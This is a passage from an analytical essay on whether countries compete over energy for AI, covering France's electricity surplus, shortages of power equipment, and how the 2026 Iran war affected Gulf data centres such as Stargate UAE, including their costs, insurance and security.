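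The two 1 GW campuses announced in France would use only about 14% of the country's electricity exports, and the government's planned growth in generation, if it happens, would cover their demand in little more than a year. So far, the loss of French electricity to neighbouring countries is a possibility for the 2030s. It would happen through the market, with data centres in France outbidding buyers such as factories in Italy. European Union law allows this, although it generally prevents a member from banning electricity exports to another.

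The yearly total also makes France's surplus look more dependable than it is. Net exports are what a country sells minus what it buys, added up over every hour of the year. Imagine a country that exports 13.5 GW for 7,000 hours and imports 3.1 GW for the other 1,760:

$$13.5 \times 7{,}000 - 3.1 \times 1{,}760 \approx 89{,}000\ \text{GWh} = 89\ \text{TWh}$$

The country in this example has the same total surplus as France, but it has nothing to spare in a fifth of all hours, so its surplus contains no firm power. Fourteen new data centres would add about 10 GW to demand in hours when the country was already importing.

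For France, those hours tend to come on cold winter evenings, because many French homes have electric heating. A cold spell usually covers much of western Europe at once, so France's neighbours are short of power then too. France can also be a net importer of electricity for a whole year, as it was in 2022, when corrosion and maintenance closed many of its reactors. Flexible data centres would therefore suit the French surplus much better than ones that have to run all the time.

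Drought, high household bills or an expiring contract, and not only AI, can lead an exporter to cut electricity sales and cause a dispute with its neighbour. Evidence that AI was the reason would be an exporter reducing a supply its neighbour depends on and giving the power to data centres, in a year when it otherwise had enough for both.

### Has any government withheld energy goods because of AI?

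The best measure of rivalry is the queue for turbines. American data centres added between two and six months to the world's backlog in a single year. Companies caused this delay by placing orders, without any government forbidding a sale, and a Vietnamese buyer with enough money and a finished plan could still join the queue.

China's ban on gallium exports comes closest to a country denying a rival energy goods because of AI. A dispute over AI chips helped cause the ban, and power equipment uses gallium. But China was retaliating over chips, and the ban also affected other products. Russia's ban on enriched uranium exports to the United States followed an American import ban that grew out of the war in Ukraine. Washington's chip controls are partly about AI, but they don't cover energy goods.

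There is no well-documented case of a government withholding energy goods to slow another country's AI. But such cases may go undocumented, because a government can hold up an export licence for months without giving a reason.

A turbine shortage would make it fairly easy for a government to openly deny turbines to other countries. In 2025, OpenAI asked the US government to use the Defense Production Act to give turbines and transformers priority. If the government ordered GE Vernova to fill American orders first, foreign customers would lose places in the queue they had already paid for, and the government, rather than the market, would be responsible for the delay. The United States would also risk retaliation, because the other two large manufacturers are German and Japanese, and their governments could put domestic customers first.

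## Gulf data centres in the 2026 war

In March 2026, Iranian attacks damaged three Amazon data centres in the Persian Gulf, so the test of denial applies to the region. The Gulf's oil exporters had been using cheap energy to attract AI companies, and the war endangered both the computers and the fuel.

### The bargain behind the Abu Dhabi campus

The United States and the UAE announced a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, during a visit by President Trump. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes it as the largest project of its kind outside the United States. The plan was for G42, an AI company that the UAE's national security adviser controls, to lead the project on a single site of 26 square kilometres. The first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster that will cost $30 billion. OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank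 are partners.

At full capacity, the campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*), or about 44 TWh a year. A quarter of American demand would be nearly 1,100 TWh, more than the IEA expects all the world's data centres to use in 2030. Unlike the United States and China, the UAE therefore has to plan its whole power system around AI.

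A data centre can bring in far more revenue than the oil needed to power it. Carnegie's model data centre draws 100 MW and earns about $2.4 billion a year. Supplying it from a power plant that turns half its fuel into electricity would take the energy in about a million barrels of oil a year. At the end of November 2026 a barrel of Brent crude, the international benchmark, cost about $95, according to AsiaOne's *Oil falls and marks first monthly loss since June* (2026), so that oil would sell for about $95 million. Most of the difference pays for chips, but an oil exporter that expects demand for oil to fall still has good reason to want the business.

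Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, Humain, also aims to build more than 6 GW of data centres and wants to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). At Stargate UAE's price per gigawatt, 6 GW would cost $180 billion, so the initial $2.5 billion would cover about 1.4% of it.

To get Nvidia's chips and other American technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Like an oil concession, the deal gives one great power access and keeps another out. American companies also get sites with electricity and a base for selling AI services in Africa and Asia. Yacoubian and Zabin of CSIS point out that the United States gives up some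 control, because the host government decides how people on its territory use the technology. Washington also risks the chips reaching China.

Export approvals are the US government's main safeguard. In late 2025 it let G42 and Humain buy Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips on condition that both companies met strict security and reporting requirements. At 2 kW per chip, G42's 5 GW campus would hold about 2.5 million chips, so the company will need American permission for many years.

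The approvals give Washington less control over chips it has already delivered. They also give it a new interest to protect, because billions of dollars' worth of American equipment would be within range of Iranian missiles.

### From the first strikes to December

The war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel started bombing Iran. Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Gulf neighbours that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Reuters reported that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

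The United States and Iran agreed a ceasefire on 8 April, but some fighting continued, according to The Business Times' *Why restoring normal traffic through Hormuz won’t be easy* (2026). That same month, Iran's armed forces released a video warning that Stargate UAE was a potential target. It included a map purportedly showing the construction site, with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". Two people told Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and had come under attack.

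The war also closed the Strait of Hormuz to most shipping. Major companies' ships were stuck in the Gulf for 110 days, until the two sides signed an interim agreement in June (Anderson, 2026, *Stranded ships have begun transiting the Strait of Hormuz*). The US Navy then lifted its blockade of Iranian ports. An estimated 80 mines still blocked the central channel, so ships had to use smaller routes through Iranian and Omani waters.

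The agreement broke down in July. The US reimposed its blockade on Iran on 15 July, according to Arab News' *US reimposes its blockade on Iran after Tehran’s attacks on ships* (2026). American forces also bombed Iran for 13 nights in a row before pausing on 25 July, according to Papadimas and Ali's *Houthis fire on Saudi oil sites* (2026). A second truce followed, but Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) reports that it had not led to a lasting settlement either.

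Since then the strait has been open but dangerous. Shipments had largely returned to pre-war levels by mid-November, according to AsiaOne's *Oil edges up as Hormuz tanker incidents highlight shipping risks* (2026), but two weeks later analysts still called Gulf crude exports weak, at 12.5 million barrels a day. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reports that on 4 December Iran said its seven conditions for reopening the strait were non-negotiable, and that more tankers came under attack. By then the US military had guided more than 4,000 commercial ships out of the Gulf, and its blockade of Iran had turned away at least 163.

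### A warning that proved mostly right

In a CSIS essay published as the war approached, Yacoubian and Zabin warned that Iran and its allies could attack data centres, the energy infrastructure that supplies them, and undersea internet cables, just as they had attacked pipelines, refineries and oil fields in earlier conflicts. They compared the risk to the 2019 drone attack on two Saudi oil-processing plants. The Houthis, an Iran-aligned movement in Yemen, claimed responsibility for that attack, which disrupted nearly half of Saudi Arabia's oil production.

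The attacks on Amazon confirmed the first part of the warning within weeks, but energy infrastructure suffered far more. A Reuters investigation published by MarineLink, *Inside Iran's Precision Strikes on Port, Energy Infrastructure* (2026), counted at least 135 drone and missile attacks on at least 84 infrastructure sites by October. Three data centres would make up less than 4% of those sites. Iran and its allies struck the Emirati port of Fujairah at least 19 times and disabled it for weeks. At Ras Laffan in Qatar, they hit two of the "cold boxes" that turn gas into liquid.

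The cables are still at risk. Many that link Asia and Europe pass through the Bab al-Mandab strait, off Yemen. In 2024, damage to four cables in the Red Sea disrupted about a quarter of the internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East. The Houthis denied cutting them. Fighting between the Houthis and Saudi Arabia escalated in late November 2026, so the danger may be growing.

This weakens one argument for putting data centres in the Gulf. A country that exports computing doesn't have to ship its product through the Strait of Hormuz, and it can still use its gas to generate electricity at home when the strait closes. But the results have to leave by cable, and the building materials still have to arrive by ship.

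### What the war does to a data centre's value

Before the war, the Carnegie Endowment's model valued a 100 MW data centre in the UAE at 3.5% more than the same site in the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues then added two war scenarios:

| | Before the war | Short war | Prolonged war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra delay | None | 6 months | 1 year |
| Increase in construction costs other than computing equipment | None | 10% | 20% |
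| War insurance each year, as a share of capital cost | None | 0.5% | 1% |
| Value compared with a US site | 3.5% more | 1.7% less | 7.8% less |

In the prolonged war, the UAE falls from first to sixth of the ten countries.

Delay accounts for only about half of that fall. The UAE site loses 11.3 percentage points of value relative to the American one, while a year's delay lowers the value of an American site by about 5.4%. Higher insurance and construction costs must explain most of the rest. Carnegie also estimates that a delay of a year and a half with no extra costs would leave the UAE in fourth place, which supports this explanation.

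The insurance assumption may be too low. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold after the fighting began, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. That is 5%, or five times the rate in their prolonged scenario. For the whole of Stargate UAE the difference would be large:

$$0.01 \times \$30\ \text{billion} = \$300\ \text{million a year} \qquad 0.05 \times \$30\ \text{billion} = \$1.5\ \text{billion a year}$$

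The price of war insurance in the first weeks of a war probably won't last for the life of a data centre, and owners may insure only part of a site. But many ordinary commercial policies exclude armed conflict, so an owner without war insurance could lose everything in one attack. The researchers call their estimates highly uncertain because there is little good data on the war's effects.

The war has lasted long enough to resemble the prolonged scenario, but the first phase of the campus has not had the delay expected in that scenario. By early December 2026, about nineteen months after the groundbreaking, the developer had finished two buildings for the first 200 MW and was starting to test them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Before the war, Carnegie estimated that a UAE project would take 22 months from approval to first operation,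 so the site could still meet that estimate.

The first 200 MW is a poor guide to how quickly the other 4.8 GW will follow, however. Builders may have received much of its equipment before the war, while later phases depend on ports such as Jebel Ali and Fujairah, where the war has disrupted deliveries. Later phases also need engineers willing to work in a war zone, probably for higher pay.

### Gas and electricity prices

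Before the war, about a fifth of the world's trade in both oil and LNG passed through Hormuz, according to MarineLink's *US, Iran Discuss Peace Deal, Restarting Shipping* (2026). World LNG trade is roughly 550 billion cubic metres a year, so a fifth is about 110 billion. If power plants burned all of it at 50% efficiency, they would generate

$$110\ \text{bcm} \times 10\ \frac{\text{TWh}}{\text{bcm}} \times 0.5 = 550\ \text{TWh a year},$$

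more than all the world's data centres used in 2025. Homes and factories burn much of the gas, but the comparison shows how much larger this threat to electricity supplies was than AI's own demand.

Most Gulf LNG normally goes to Asia, so Asian buyers lost their deliveries first. They had to bid for cargoes from elsewhere, which raised the price for Europe too. Many long-term Asian contracts also tie the price of gas to the price of oil, so expensive crude raises gas bills some months later. Brent rose above $110 a barrel in October, when traders feared the war would escalate, then fell by almost a fifth in November.

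Higher gas prices then raise electricity prices. In much of Europe, the most expensive plant needed at a given hour sets the wholesale price for all plants, and that plant often burns gas. If a gas plant is 50% efficient, a rise of $10 per megawatt-hour in the price of gas adds $20 to the cost of each megawatt-hour of electricity it produces. Gas sets the price less often in countries with plenty of nuclear or hydroelectric power. In countries that regulate electricity prices, as many in Asia do, the government or the utility may cover the extra cost at first, but customers or taxpayers eventually pay it.

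Data centres can bear such increases more easily than almost anyone else. An extra $20 per megawatt-hour would cost a 100 MW site about $17.5 million a year, less than 1% of the revenue in Carnegie's model. A household that uses 3,500 kWh a year would pay another $70, which poorer families would notice far more. Expensive gas is therefore less likely to affect data centres through their electricity bills than through politics, if voters object to sharing scarce power with them.

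The price of gas matters even less to American sites with their own turbines. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that doubling the price would cut the value of such a site by only $20 million, because the gas plant is mainly there to supply power until the site is connected to the grid. The United States also produces its own gas, which gives it protection that Japan and South Korea lack.

The closure has changed some countries' energy plans. The IEA, for example, linked the surge in Philippine solar panel imports to the fuel crisis. It is harder to show that the closure changed where companies put data centres. It strengthened the case for building in countries with their own fuel, nuclear plants or hydropower, such as the United States, France and Canada, but companies already had other reasons to build there.

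### Dispersed, but not abandoned

The clearest change of plan is in the UAE. In September, six people told Reuters that the government was revising the design of the 5 GW campus. The first phase would go ahead with better protection from air attack. The rest would probably become a network of data centres across the country, some underground. Officials were also considering air defences, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, and back-up power and cooling. G42 said work was progressing as planned and that it continually reviewed the details for security.

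At $30 billion per gigawatt, a finished 5 GW campus would put $150 billion of equipment on one site. Splitting it into ten 500 MW sites would limit the loss from a single successful attack to about $15 billion. But each site would need its own grid connection and protection, and companies could no longer use all 5 GW for a single training run.

Officials are also considering putting the most sensitive data, including military data, inside mountains. The UAE's mountains are in the northern and northeastern emirates of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah. Rock would protect the computers, but the power lines and cooling equipment outside would still be exposed. Fujairah's port has been among Iran's most frequent targets.

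Investors have stayed in the Gulf, at least in public. *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* (Combs, 2026) reports a claim made at a forum in June that major companies "aren't going to walk away" from the region. People at such events often have projects to promote, and the article appeared in an Emirati newspaper. Humain also says its programme is on schedule. The finished buildings in Abu Dhabi are better evidence that investors are staying. Their developer is also about to deliver a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, another emirate, according to *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026).

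Companies that have spent billions on a site will usually finish it, even if they would not choose the same place again. Where they build the next few gigawatts will better show whether the war has put them off the Gulf. If the later phases get their chips and financing on the original timetable, the war will have made Gulf data centres more expensive but not unattractive.

### Energy, computing or owners?

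Iran probably did not attack the Amazon sites because of their energy. Damaging a data centre takes no electricity away from other users and leaves more for them. An attacker who wanted to deprive AI of power would do better to hit the power stations and substations that supply it. Iran did attack a great deal of energy infrastructure, but Reuters' investigation describes the results as economic damage and leverage over the United States. Both would have been valuable to Iran even if AI did not exist.

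Computing is a more plausible reason for Iran to target data centres. Cloud data centres serve banks, governments and sometimes armed forces, so Iran could have expected an attack to disrupt its enemies. But when Iran threatened Stargate UAE, the site was still under construction and had no computing to disrupt. Iran could still have meant the threat to frighten investors or prevent the site's future use.

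The data centres' ownership and location explain both the attacks and the threat. Amazon and OpenAI are American companies, and Iran was attacking countries that hosted American forces. Ownership was not Iran's only criterion, since it also hit Gulf airports and a large aluminium smelter in Abu Dhabi. Most likely, Iran wanted to make the American alliance harmful to its neighbours, and American data centres were valuable, visible and hard to defend. This motive is difficult to separate from a military one, because American ownership would also make the computing useful to American forces.

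The physical evidence is inconclusive. Gulf governments restrict photographs of damage, and in at least 34 statements they blamed falling debris from drones and missiles they had shot down. Many of the strikes Reuters studied were too precise for debris to be the whole explanation, but a precise strike on an oil port does not prove what Iran was aiming at when a data centre was hit.

The attacks count as denial of AI compute by force under the test of denial, although slowing American AI was probably not their main purpose. The denial of energy in this war was mostly the old kind. Iran blocked its neighbours' oil and gas, and the United States blocked Iran's.

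### How far the oil comparison goes

Data centres share some of the weaknesses of oil facilities. Both are large, fixed and expensive, and rely on a few parts that take a long time to replace. A drone that destroys a data centre's transformers or cooling equipment can shut down thousands of undamaged chips, as damage to the cold boxes at Ras Laffan can stop gas exports from wells that still work.

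An attack on a big oil producer raises the price for every importer, while the damage to Amazon mainly hurt customers who relied on its Gulf sites. Those who kept copies of their data elsewhere could move their work to another region. Oil importers had reserves. The US Strategic Petroleum Reserve fell to 270.5 million barrels in November, its lowest level since 1982, as the government released oil to make up for lost supply. Computing can't be stored like oil, so a customer needs a second data centre ready before the first one fails.

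The Gulf also hosts little of the world's AI compute. The 200 MW in Abu Dhabi is about 1% of the 20 GW of AI servers that the IEA expects companies to install in 2030 alone. The same strikes would have done much more damage if the UAE and Saudi Arabia had already built the 11 GW they plan.

The war showed that a state will attack commercial data centres and that insurers and governments will respond, but a single war can't show how often this will happen. Iran was fighting for its survival against a stronger enemy, the sites were within easy range, and one of them was near an American air base. Similar conditions could apply to data centres in South Korea, Taiwan or Poland if a war began there, but much less to those in Texas or Finland. Iran also wasn't competing for the lead in AI, so its attacks provide little evidence of what China or the United States would do to slow the other. A planned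 attack on the power supply of a rival's AI sites, outside a war begun for other reasons, would be much stronger evidence that countries had begun to fight over electricity for AI.
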